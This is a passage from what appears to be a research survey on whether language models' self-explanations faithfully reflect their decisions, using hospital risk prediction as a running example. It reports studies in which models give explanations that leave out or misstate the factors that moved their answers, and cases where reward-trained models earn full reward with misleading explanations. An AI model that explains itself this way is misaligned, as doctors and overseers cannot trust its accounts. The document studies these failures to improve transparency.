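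If the explanations had mentioned it, the observer could have predicted 804 decisions correctly, for an NSG of 34.7%. The omission lowers the NSG by 1.4 points, which is less than the statistical uncertainty in GPT-5.2's score, about 2.5 points either way. The test would therefore hardly register a bias that a regulator would consider serious. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues would find the bias if it were run on enough applications, because it counts only the decisions that flipped. But the bank couldn't use that search to learn how well the explanations account for the other decisions.

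Averages also hide large differences between subjects. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the NSG across all models was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, and several models had negative scores on the dilemmas. On separate questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. A hospital can't assume that explanations that work well for predicting diabetes will work as well where a patient's ethnicity or income might influence the model.

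The study did not find that models generally conceal their use of race or gender. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the second person differed in race, sex or age, but they were more common when education differed. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed one income prediction when race and marital status changed, and its explanation had mentioned neither. Because no explanation can rule out that religion affects a bank's loan decisions, a bank that wants to know should change the religion in many applications and compare the results.

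### Asking what would change the answer

A doctor can ask what would have to be different for the model to classify a patient as low-risk, instead of asking for its reasons. The answer might be a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135. This is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation, and it can be tested by running the model on the case with the blood pressure changed to 110.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on income, house prices and heart disease. They kept the tasks small enough to ask each model about every possible case, such as all 1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol for heart disease. They could then find the smallest change that would flip each answer and compare it with the change the model had proposed.

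An explanation is valid if the proposed change flips the answer. A valid explanation is minimal if no smaller change would flip it. The researchers measured the size of a change on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases. The excess distance is the size of the proposed change minus the size of the smallest change that flips the answer.

When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, most explanations were valid but far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid explanation every time, but its average excess distance on the heart disease dataset was 0.50, half the span of the dataset. In 34% of those cases, it chose the most extreme point available. Almost any model would call a patient with the lowest possible risk factors low-risk, so such an explanation gives little information about this model's threshold. This is a reason not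 to judge counterfactual explanations only by how often they flip the answer.

When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of valid explanations fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found an exact smallest change in 15% of cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. Changes that are too small are more dangerous than oversized ones, because a doctor could tell a patient that slightly lower blood pressure would make the model classify him as low-risk when it wouldn't.

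Mayne and colleagues found that neither unstable answers nor the measure of distance was the main obstacle. On the income task, 91% of the failed changes for Llama 3.3 70B still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prompt. Reasoning models picked the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time, yet they did no better at explaining themselves.

The likely cause is that the models don't predict their own answers. In the 30 reasoning texts the researchers read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never checked whether a change would flip its own decision. It reasoned as if some other system had made the prediction. Prompting it to predict its own answers raised the share of valid explanations only from 21% to 23%. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate session.

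This fits with the small advantage models had in explaining their own answers. Someone who knows roughly which facts a model relies on can predict many of its answers, but finding the exact point where an answer flips takes much more precise knowledge. The doctor can avoid the problem by entering a lower blood pressure and running the model again, which also shows how far a risk estimate moves.

### Explaining a risk predictor that the model builds

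A hospital can also ask a language model to write the code for a risk predictor and explain it. Anyone can then check the explanation against the code, without having to edit patients' records. But an accurate explanation is of limited use if the program predicts the wrong thing.

Suppose that 100 patients have similar, worrying notes. Without a specialist's visit 30 of them would die, and with one only 10 would. If the hospital sent a specialist to all of them, its records show a death rate of 10%. A predictor trained on those records would rate the next such patient as fairly safe, and the ward might decide that she doesn't need a specialist. The ward needs to know her risk without the visit:

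$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, \text{ no visit})$$

Here Y = 1 means death and X stands for the facts in the record. One remedy is to train only on patients who didn't get a visit, provided enough of them have similar notes.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether models recognise this problem. They asked 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models to build predictors for child welfare, healthcare and job training, collected 9,240 responses, and read the code without running it. The table gives the share of responses whose code was written to predict the right target. The newer group includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

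| Guidance in the prompt | Setting | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| None | Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| None | Job training | 20% | 78% |
| How decisions affect outcomes | Child welfare | 51% | 100% |
| How decisions affect outcomes | Healthcare | 57% | 99% |
| How decisions affect outcomes | Job training | 51% | 99% |

Both groups succeeded at least 99% of the time when the prompt also specified the target, the assumption and the method. The good results on job training may be partly due to familiarity with the dataset, which researchers have studied for decades.

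The explanations were more accurate than the choice of target. One of the researchers read 105 responses from newer models and found that only three misdescribed their code. Without guidance, 40% of the newer models' healthcare responses mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but didn't correct for this in the code. Of those 60 responses, 25 stated that the code did not estimate the risk without the intervention, so a hospital that read them carefully would know it had the wrong predictor.

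False claims to have estimated the right target were rarer. Given a plain description of the setting, the older models made them in 8.1% of responses and the newer models in 0.15%. These figures can't be compared directly with results from the tests of self-explanations, because a model describing code has just written that code in its own text, while a model explaining its risk estimate has no such record of how it reached the estimate.

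The explanations seldom included the assumptions behind the method. Training only on patients without a visit works if, among patients with the same recorded facts, the decision to send a specialist was unrelated to their risk. This assumption fails if doctors sent specialists to patients who looked ill in ways nobody recorded. The patients without a visit would then be healthier, and the predictor would underestimate the risk. When Zhang and Coston prompted the models to use this method, only 2.4% of the older models' correct responses included any such assumption, compared with 21% of the newer models'.

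## What fine-tuning on a task does to explanations

A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own discharge notes may want the model to explain its estimates. Training a model on judgements alone, without example explanations, can give it some ability to describe what drives them. In the closest test to this so far, the weights that two OpenAI models reported giving to different factors matched their measured weights moderately well. But small models trained in much the same way made good decisions and described them badly. These tests used choices and classifications, and none measured how well a fine-tuned model explains a probability.

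### Reasons copied from someone else

Developers who want explanations from a fine-tuned model usually train it to imitate examples written by people or by another model, the teacher. CLSGen learned to write explanations this way. The model being trained, the student, scores best when it reproduces the teacher's explanation. The teacher wrote that explanation without any information about how the student uses the note, so this training does not reward the student for describing its own computation.

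Suppose one hospital sends dying patients to nursing homes, and another uses nursing homes for short recovery stays. A model trained on the first hospital's records would learn to raise its risk estimate for the words "nursing home", and a model trained on the second's would learn to lower it. If the same teacher writes "Her move to a nursing home suggests that she is frail" for both models, both learn to write it. The sentence would be right for the first model by luck and would give the wrong direction for the second.

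Reasons that a student model copies from its teacher can still be right. Both models may rely on the same facts, and a student that writes its reason before its answer can learn to use that reason. *SCOTT* (2023) tested this by replacing half the tokens in a student's rationale and checking whether its answers got worse. It concludes that a student needs a consistent teacher to be faithful. Larger students were more accurate, but their rationales were less useful to an observer trying to predict their answers.

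Scores for such students also depend heavily on the training method. In *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024), one method's rationales improved an observer's predictions of the student's answers by 3 percentage points, compared with 36 for the paper's own method and 39 for the teacher. But this measure omits Hase and colleagues' adjustment for leaking, so a rationale that merely gives away the answer gets full credit. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) measures "faithfulness" by having a language model judge whether the rationale supports the student's answer. A student could score well on this by copying a persuasive style.

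For explanations to reflect the student model's own computations, the training examples have to come from measurements of that model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such measurements, including how an answer changed when they removed part of the input. Fine-tuning a model to explain its own computations generally worked better than fine-tuning a different model to explain them.

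### Following a rule without being able to state it

A model fine-tuned without example explanations has to explain its judgements using what it learned from the judgements themselves. In an early test of this, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, to classify strings of five words by simple rules, such as whether the string contains "lizard". For ten rules, it classified more than 90% of the strings correctly, including ones designed to mislead it. But when the researchers asked it for the rule, it was wrong in all 200 cases. After further training on correct explanations, its accuracy at explaining the rule was still 0% for seven of the ten rules and rose above 15% for only one.

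The failure is more striking because the prompt also contained labelled examples from which a careful reader could have worked out the rule. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the right rule 72% of the time for the three rules it applied best. But it could have inferred the rule from the examples, so this isn't evidence that it could describe its own processing.

### Stating known weights

A risk estimate usually depends on several facts that count to different degrees, so a rule about one word is a poor substitute for it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a closer test. They used 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between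 −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i z_i$$

where z is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 of these choices, 50 for each character, without including the weights in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights it had learned. These estimates correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to report how heavily they weighed each attribute, and averaged ten reports per character. The table gives the correlation between these stated weights and the weights estimated from the models' choices.

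| Characters and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original characters, reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Original characters, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Original characters, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

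Because the weights were random, a model could not use common sense to work out whether Macbeth liked high ceilings. The first row confirms this, since the original models' guesses were almost unrelated to the weights the fine-tuned models had learned.

For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The new characters in the last two rows had not appeared in the training on choices, so the models chose for them using the preferences they already had. Their reports on these preferences improved too, which suggests that the training on reports taught a more general skill. The researchers tested only decisions that involve weighing listed attributes.

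If both sets of weights followed bell curves, the stated weight would have the right sign for about 68% of attributes at a correlation of 0.54, and about 77% at 0.74. Most of the errors would concern attributes that mattered little, but a doctor couldn't tell which attributes those were. People's reports on their own choices are imperfect too. The best correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for them is about 0.80.

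Even correct weights describe how a model estimates risk in general, not why it gave one patient a particular estimate. A risk model might give more weight to discharge to a nursing home than to age. But if an 81-year-old goes back to her own flat, the nursing home adds nothing to her estimate, and her age may be the main reason for it. If a patient is described by five listed attributes, multiplying each weight by the patient's value shows how much each attribute contributed to the estimate, but a discharge note has no such list.

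Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models inspect their own processing. Training on choices might also have taught them to report matching weights. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but they too say that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring the decision as it happens.

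A doctor doesn't need the model to monitor itself as long as its stored self-knowledge matches its decisions. But another round of fine-tuning could change those decisions and leave the model's explanations out of date. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models that had learned to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed, which is somewhat reassuring. However, a model might predict its answer just by computing it internally, which wouldn't require it to identify what caused the answer.

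### Good decisions before good reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* with openly available Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and intended weights. Only the largest model's reports began to recover their earlier accuracy. Reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with the learned weights, so they tended to describe an attribute as a drawback when it made the model more likely to choose an option. The researchers have no explanation for this.

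Before fine-tuning, all the models except the smallest reported their preferences more accurately than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. Fine-tuning changed the choices, but most of the models did not report their new preferences accurately.

A separately tuned 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good decisions before it learned to report accurately how it made them. In a copy saved early in training, the learned weights already correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but the stated weights correlated with the learned ones at only 0.25. Three times as far into training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A developer who stopped training once the decisions were good would have had a model whose reports were misleading.

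The 0.83 may overstate the reports' accuracy, because the researchers chose the training settings from 15 candidates partly by how accurate the reports were. In the only run where they let the model reason before responding, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training.

The delay may depend on where the model stores its new preferences. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the preferences appeared to be stored five or six layers earlier in the accurate copy than in the inaccurate one. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were much more accurate than when they also trained later layers. If this works for risk estimates, a developer could improve a model's reports without any example explanations.

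CLSGen is built on a model with 8 billion parameters, a size at which Qwen3's reports went wrong. CLSGen's explanations may be better than those reports because it uses a different model family and does a different task, but its good predictions of death aren't evidence that its explanations are better.

### Describing a general tendency

Describing one broad tendency may be easier for a model than stating five weights. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Plunkett and colleagues recount that the models could then report this tendency, although nothing in their prompts hinted at it and nobody had trained them to describe themselves.

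Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran the test on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They asked, for example, whether the model preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All its responses matched the training. The researchers got the same result without fine-tuning by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the original model's internal state. The vector is the same whatever the model reads, so a correct self-description doesn't require a record of how the model weighed a particular gamble.

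A model can describe its general tendencies correctly without explaining a particular risk estimate. A hospital's model might correctly write "I tend to rate frail patients as high-risk" beside every estimate, including one that rose because of a blood test. Because the sentence never varies, it can't show which facts changed each estimate, and the correlational counterfactual test (CCT) would be undefined. A model that usually overestimates risk can also underestimate it for one patient, and the general statement would then mislead the doctor. An auditor could still use the statement to decide which patients to test the model on.

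A self-description may also hold for only one task. Bozoukov and colleagues compared the steering vectors for risky choices with those for writing insecure code and found them almost unrelated. Applying one task's vectors to the other task rarely produced the right self-description.

### Training on answers alone

Many hospitals have records of outcomes but no explanations, so the easiest way to fine-tune a model is on answers alone. In the CLSGen experiments, training this way eventually destroyed the model's ability to write. Milder damage is harder to notice. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B on the answers to medical exam questions and common-sense questions, and on school mathematics problems with worked steps.

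The researchers then had each model reason step by step before answering. To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, they cut the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps and asked for the answer. In other tests, they replaced the later steps with dots or paraphrased them.

After training on common-sense questions or one of the medical datasets, Llama more often gave its original answer when the researchers cut its reasoning short, so its answers depended less on the written reasoning. The GPT models changed little. Llama's written reasoning could also deteriorate. In one response about a man with a painful eye, it repeated in step after step that his symptoms were "a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately".

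This evidence is narrow because it comes from one small, compressed model. It concerns only causal faithfulness, not whether the reasoning correctly describes what led to the answer.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tested descriptions more directly in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They used two versions of Tulu 2, which is based on Meta's Llama 2. Each model classified a text and named the word that mattered most. The explanation counted as faithful if blacking out that word changed the classification. The table gives the share of faithful explanations before and after training on correct labels alone.

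| Model | Training | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | Labels | 14.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |

Training on labels barely changed the scores for sentiment but roughly halved those for news topics. When Doi and colleagues instead trained the models to name words whose influence on the model they had measured, the scores rose in most settings.

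The lower scores for news may reflect more certain classifications rather than worse explanations. If training makes a model more certain, removing any one word will change fewer of its classifications, even when the model names the right word. In the sentiment task, blacking out the word with the greatest measured influence changed the classification in only 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. Measuring this maximum before and after training would show whether the explanations had worsened or the classifications had just become harder to change.

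### Prompts and general training

Developers can also change a model's explanations without fine-tuning it for a task. In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied prompts, worked examples and general instruction training. They applied Matton and colleagues' test, which edits whole concepts, to 20 medical exam questions and 20 questions about social bias. The table compares versions of Llama 3 on the medical questions, with 90% intervals.

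| Model | Trained on raw text | Trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.02 (−0.27 to 0.31) | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.59) |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.38) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.51) |

Instruction training raised both scores, but all four intervals include zero. The raw-text versions tended to write longer, sometimes confusing explanations, and their answers often changed a lot when the researchers edited the questions. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that the higher scores may partly reflect better instruction-following. Learning to follow all kinds of requests is also very different from learning to predict deaths from one hospital's notes.

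Asking for the explanation after the answer raised the smaller Llama's medical score from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.17 to 0.06.

McMillan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini and the larger Llama worked examples written by each other instead of their own. On the social-bias questions, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.51 to 0.49 and Llama's from 0.69 to 0.61. This would fit the worry about copied reasons, but the changes are small compared with the uncertainty, and Llama's score rose on the medical questions. A hospital would have to compare prompts on its own model, with far more than 20 questions.

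### What remains untested for probabilities

The effect of fine-tuning depends on what the training examples contain and on the size of the model.

| Training examples | Effect on explanations | Output in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Little change in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4; some damage in smaller models | Classes and exam answers |
| Choices based on fixed weights | Moderate to good reports from large models, poor ones from small models | Choice between two options |
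| Consistently risky choices | Correct description of the tendency | Choice between gambles |
| Outcomes with a teacher's reasons (CLSGen) | Explanations fit the written verdict; faithfulness unknown | Probability of death |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence (RLCR) | Better confidence estimates; faithfulness unknown | Probability of a right answer |

The experiments that trained models to give probabilities did not check whether the text named the causes of those probabilities, and the experiments with known causes did not use probabilities. With a few changes, the design by Plunkett and colleagues could fill this gap. A researcher could write artificial discharge notes that each contain five facts, x₁ to x₅, give the facts random weights, and calculate each patient's risk:

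$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Here b sets the overall death rate. The researcher would decide at random, with probability r, whether each patient dies, and fine-tune the model on the outcomes. The researcher could then infer the weights the model had learned from its estimates for new notes. Multiplying each weight by the difference between the patient's value and the average would give each factor's contribution to an estimate. The researcher could then check whether a one-sentence explanation names the largest contribution and gets its direction right. In some versions, the random weights would make a nursing home lower the risk of death. If the model still said it raised the risk, it would be repeating medical common sense instead of explaining its own estimate.

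## Training models to name what moved their decisions

A developer who has measured what influences a model's decisions can train the model to report it. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to report these influences as numerical weights, and its reports became more accurate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a way to do the same with explanations in ordinary sentences.

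### Rewarding the right mentions

The method turns the counterfactual test into a training signal. After the model has answered the original and the edited question, it receives the edited question with its own answer in a new session and writes an explanation. With D = 1 for a changed answer and M = 1 for a mention, as before, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = D \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq D \end{cases}$$

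The model earns a point for mentioning a word that changed its answer, and also for leaving out a word that didn't.

The researchers then adjust the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model writes 16 explanations for each case, and each one gets an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average reward in units of the group's standard deviation s:

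$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Training makes explanations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the word "permanently" changed a decision and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25, so those four have an advantage of 1.73 and the other twelve have −0.58. If none of the 16 mentions the word, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that case. The method can therefore make disclosure more common only if the model sometimes discloses by chance.

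In half of the training cases, the insertion changed the answer. Most random words leave the answer unchanged, so without this balance a model could do well in training by never mentioning the inserted word.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on sentence pairs and on questions about social situations. They used two kinds of insertion: random adjectives or adverbs, and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." The opinion always favoured a wrong answer.

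### Detection and disclosure

The researchers also tried supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They showed the model an inserted word or opinion, asked whether it had changed the model's decision, and trained the model to give the measured answer, "yes" or "no". On new test cases, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. But when the trained models had to explain a decision, they often left out the influence or wrote that the word had not affected them.

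Reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves did teach models to disclose what moved their decisions. The table gives the phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a factor and whether that factor changed the decision. The new tasks were choosing the sentence that violates common sense and answering yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

| Model | Insertion | Before | After | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
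|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

If omissions and false mentions are equally common, a phi-CCT of 0.66 on balanced data means that 83% of the explanations correctly mentioned or left out the insertion. A score of 0.40 means 70%, and guessing would give 50%.

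This comparison doesn't show that disclosure requires reinforcement learning, because one group of models learned to answer a yes-or-no question about an insertion and the other learned to write explanations. A fairer comparison would use supervised training on explanations that mention an insertion only when it mattered. A developer could collect such explanations from the model's own samples.

The published account also reports some of its results inconsistently. The text gives the same test scores on opinions, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, for both supervised training and reinforcement learning, but in the tables these are the scores for reinforcement learning. The table for supervised training gives Qwen 0.592 and seems to have two of Llama's rows swapped, because it shows Llama doing far better on the kind of insertion it hadn't trained on. Llama's scores on training and test cases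 are also identical to three decimals in that table, so Qwen's results are the safer evidence that supervised training teaches detection.

Another mix-up affects the researchers' tentative argument that Llama had learned a general rule of disclosing whatever influences it. They base this on a score of 0.178 on opinions after training on random words, but according to the table, 0.178 is the score of a model trained on opinions and tested on random words. Training on random words raised Llama's score on opinions only from 0.038 to 0.057. Qwen scored 0.21 on random words both with and without training on opinions.

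### Why the scores may have risen

The high scores on opinions may not require self-knowledge. The teacher's suggested answer is always wrong, so if the model's answer matches it, the suggestion probably changed the answer. The model sees its own answer before it explains, so it could learn to mention the teacher whenever the two match. This rule would work especially well on the new tasks, which offer only two answers, but random words provide no such clue. That would explain why disclosure carried over to new tasks for opinions but hardly at all for random words. The researchers don't compare their models with this rule, which anyone who can see the suggestion and the answer could apply without the model's help.

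An explanation can also earn the reward by mentioning an influence without disclosing that it changed the answer. In one printed example, Qwen was asked whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. Its answer changed from "no" to "maybe" when it was told that a colleague favoured "maybe" (option C). The trained model argued for "maybe" from the cyclist's clothes and then added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earned the full reward, though a reader would think the model had checked the colleague's view, not that this view was the reason its answer changed.

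In another example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. The program had inserted the odd word "tutorially" into one of the options. Llama chose the option about making sure the directions were accurate, but explained that Remy would carry on without worrying about accuracy or a "tutorially" organised style. The explanation contradicts the answer, but it also earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

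The researchers also measured each insertion's influence only once, before training, and training may change the model's decisions. Suppose that "permanently" pushed the old woman's estimate above the ward's threshold at the start but no longer does so halfway through. The reward still favours mentioning it, so the model learns to cite a word that no longer changes its decision. The researchers acknowledge this problem but did not measure how much the decisions changed. They also describe the final test inconsistently, in one place as comparing the explanations with the trained model's decisions and in another as comparing them with the original model's. If the second description is right, the scores don't show whether the explanations fit the trained model.

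Explanations became shorter during training, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the inserted word by accident. This may suit a doctor who wants one sentence, but the reward covers only the inserted word, so the training doesn't discourage the model from leaving out other facts that influenced it. The researchers also checked whether the models had started copying the question to hit the right word, and found no significant increase.

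### A reward for a probability

On the old woman's discharge note, this reward would train a model not to mention a word that raised its risk estimate. Inserting "bedbound" raised the estimate from 0.12 to 0.42, but none of the six inserted words changed the decision. A model would therefore lose the point for mentioning "bedbound" and get it every time for mentioning none of the words.

One remedy is to replace the changed decision with the impact I, the absolute change in the estimate, and to charge a fixed price τ for each mention:

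$$R = M\,(I - \tau)$$

With τ = 0.05, mentioning "bedbound" adds 0.25 to the reward, mentioning "permanently" adds 0.17, and mentioning "anxious" subtracts 0.04. Mentioning nothing gives a reward of 0. Because τ determines how long the explanations become, the developer could set it according to how much it harms a reader to hear about a fact that had little or no effect on the estimate.

Standard GRPO would undo this grading. All 16 explanations concern the same insertion, so I − τ is the same for each. If a share m of them mention the word, the standard deviation of their rewards is

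$$s = |I - \tau|\,\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

Dividing by s cancels the size of I − τ and leaves only its sign. A word with an impact of 0.06 would then affect training as much as "bedbound". The developer would have to leave out the division for larger influences to count more in training.

Like the CCT, this reward would still accept "being bedbound will help her recover". To penalise a wrong direction or size, a second model could read the explanation and the estimate for the edited note, then guess the estimate for the note without the inserted word. If the guess is g and the true estimate is r, the reward is

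$$R = -(g - r)^2$$

In the "permanently" example, the model estimates 0.34 for the edited note and 0.12 for the original. If the explanation doesn't mention the word, it gives little indication that the estimate would change, so the second model might guess 0.34 for the original, for a penalty of 0.048. If the explanation says the permanent move is the main reason for concern, the guess might fall to 0.15, for a penalty of 0.001. Estimates that vary from run to run would need to be averaged first, or the model would be trained to explain random variation.

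### Training on measured word influence

A developer can also compute a faithful explanation in advance and train the model to reproduce it. Doi and colleagues did this with single words. They blacked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's own classification ŷ fell:

$$I(w) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

The word with the largest fall became the target answer. Depending on the format, the model names this word, repeats the text with the word blacked out, or replaces the word so that the classification should change, for example by turning "I hate waking up early" into "I love waking up early". The researchers trained two versions of Tulu 2 on 50,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other skills.

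An explanation passed the test if making the change it indicated altered the classification. The share that passed rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and format. When the explanation named a word in the sentiment task, the share rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one. These scores are close to the maximums of 34% and 30%, which the models would reach by always naming the most influential word.

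When Doi and colleagues let the models use as many words as they liked, the larger model's score for naming words rose from 23% to 44%. Naming more words removes more of the text, which makes the classification more likely to change whichever words are named. So the researchers also compared explanations of equal length, from one to five words. They did this only on the sentiment task, where naming words was the only format that improved at every length. Models trained to name words also improved somewhat on tasks they hadn't trained on, and did better in the other two formats. Nobody tested whether the gains carry over to full sentences, where the model has to connect the words and say what they mean for the outcome.

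The trained model named words such as "not" and "hate" for sentiment, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics. The researchers see this as a sign that it had learned more than a fixed list. But a person asked which word best indicates the sentiment or topic would choose much the same ones, so training may have taught the model to name words that are good indicators in general, rather than the ones that moved its own decisions. A classifier that relied on unusual cues, such as punctuation, would be a harder test.

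This way of measuring influence also works better on short texts than on discharge notes. If a note mentions heart failure eight times, blacking out one mention barely changes the estimate, so each mention looks unimportant. A hospital would have to remove all references to a fact at once, as Matton and colleagues did.

### Scoring an explanation by the evidence it gives

An explanation that would support the opposite answer equally well is a poor one. Zhao and Daumé, in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, give the example of GPT-4 explaining whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. It cited the review's positive language as a reason for either verdict. Their measure, PEX (prediction-explanation consistency), detects such cases by checking how the explanation affects the model that made the prediction. For an input x, a prediction a and an explanation e, the score is

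$$\text{PEX} = \ln\frac{P(a \mid x, e)}{P(\text{not } a \mid x, e)} - \ln\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(\text{not } a \mid x)}$$

This is the change in the log odds of the prediction when the model reads the explanation along with the input. Statisticians call it the weight of evidence. If a model put the old woman's risk of death at 0.12 from the note alone and at 0.20 with the explanation added, the explanation would have a weight of 0.61 in favour of death.

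Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned three models to spot fake hotel and product reviews and scored the models' explanations. Scores were negative for 86% of Mistral's explanations, 75% of Llama 2's and 62% of Yi-1.5's, meaning that those explanations counted against the model's own prediction. The researchers call these explanations inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

The label is too harsh for some of them. If a model's confidence in its prediction falls from 99.9% to 99% after it reads the explanation, the score is −2.3, even though the confidence has barely changed. The fine-tuned models had also learned to classify reviews without any analysis attached, so the extra text may have lowered their confidence regardless of its content. Scoring a neutral sentence in place of the explanation would show how much of the drop comes from the format. The scores also depended on the wording of the prompt.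 Rank correlations between the scores from three versions were roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

The researchers also used the score to train the models. They had each model write 80 explanations per review and paired high-scoring ones with low-scoring ones. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the high-scoring explanation in each pair more likely and the other less likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point. The table gives the average PEX.

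| Model | Hotels, before | Hotels, after | Products, before | Products, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Every average score rose, but three stayed negative. Preference training can only select among explanations the model already writes. For Mistral, even the best explanation sampled for each hotel review scored −2.1 on average.

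A higher PEX could just mean more persuasive text, so Zhao and Daumé added a different test. A second model, the student, learned from 10 or 20 of the first model's predictions with their explanations, then predicted the first model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing explanations. The students' F1 was between 1.5 and 9.7 points higher with explanations from the preference-trained models than with explanations from before that training. This is better evidence than the PEX scores, but it isn't conclusive. The first model was right about most reviews, so explanations that taught the student how to spot fake reviews in general would also have improved the student's predictions.

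Developers would need to modify PEX before using it for risk estimates. A balanced explanation of a 0.12 risk of death should leave the estimate about where it was and so score near 0, while a one-sided argument for survival would score higher. Preference training on PEX would therefore teach a model to argue one-sidedly for its prediction. Developers should instead reward explanations that leave the estimate at 0.12.

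### Matching stated rules to behaviour

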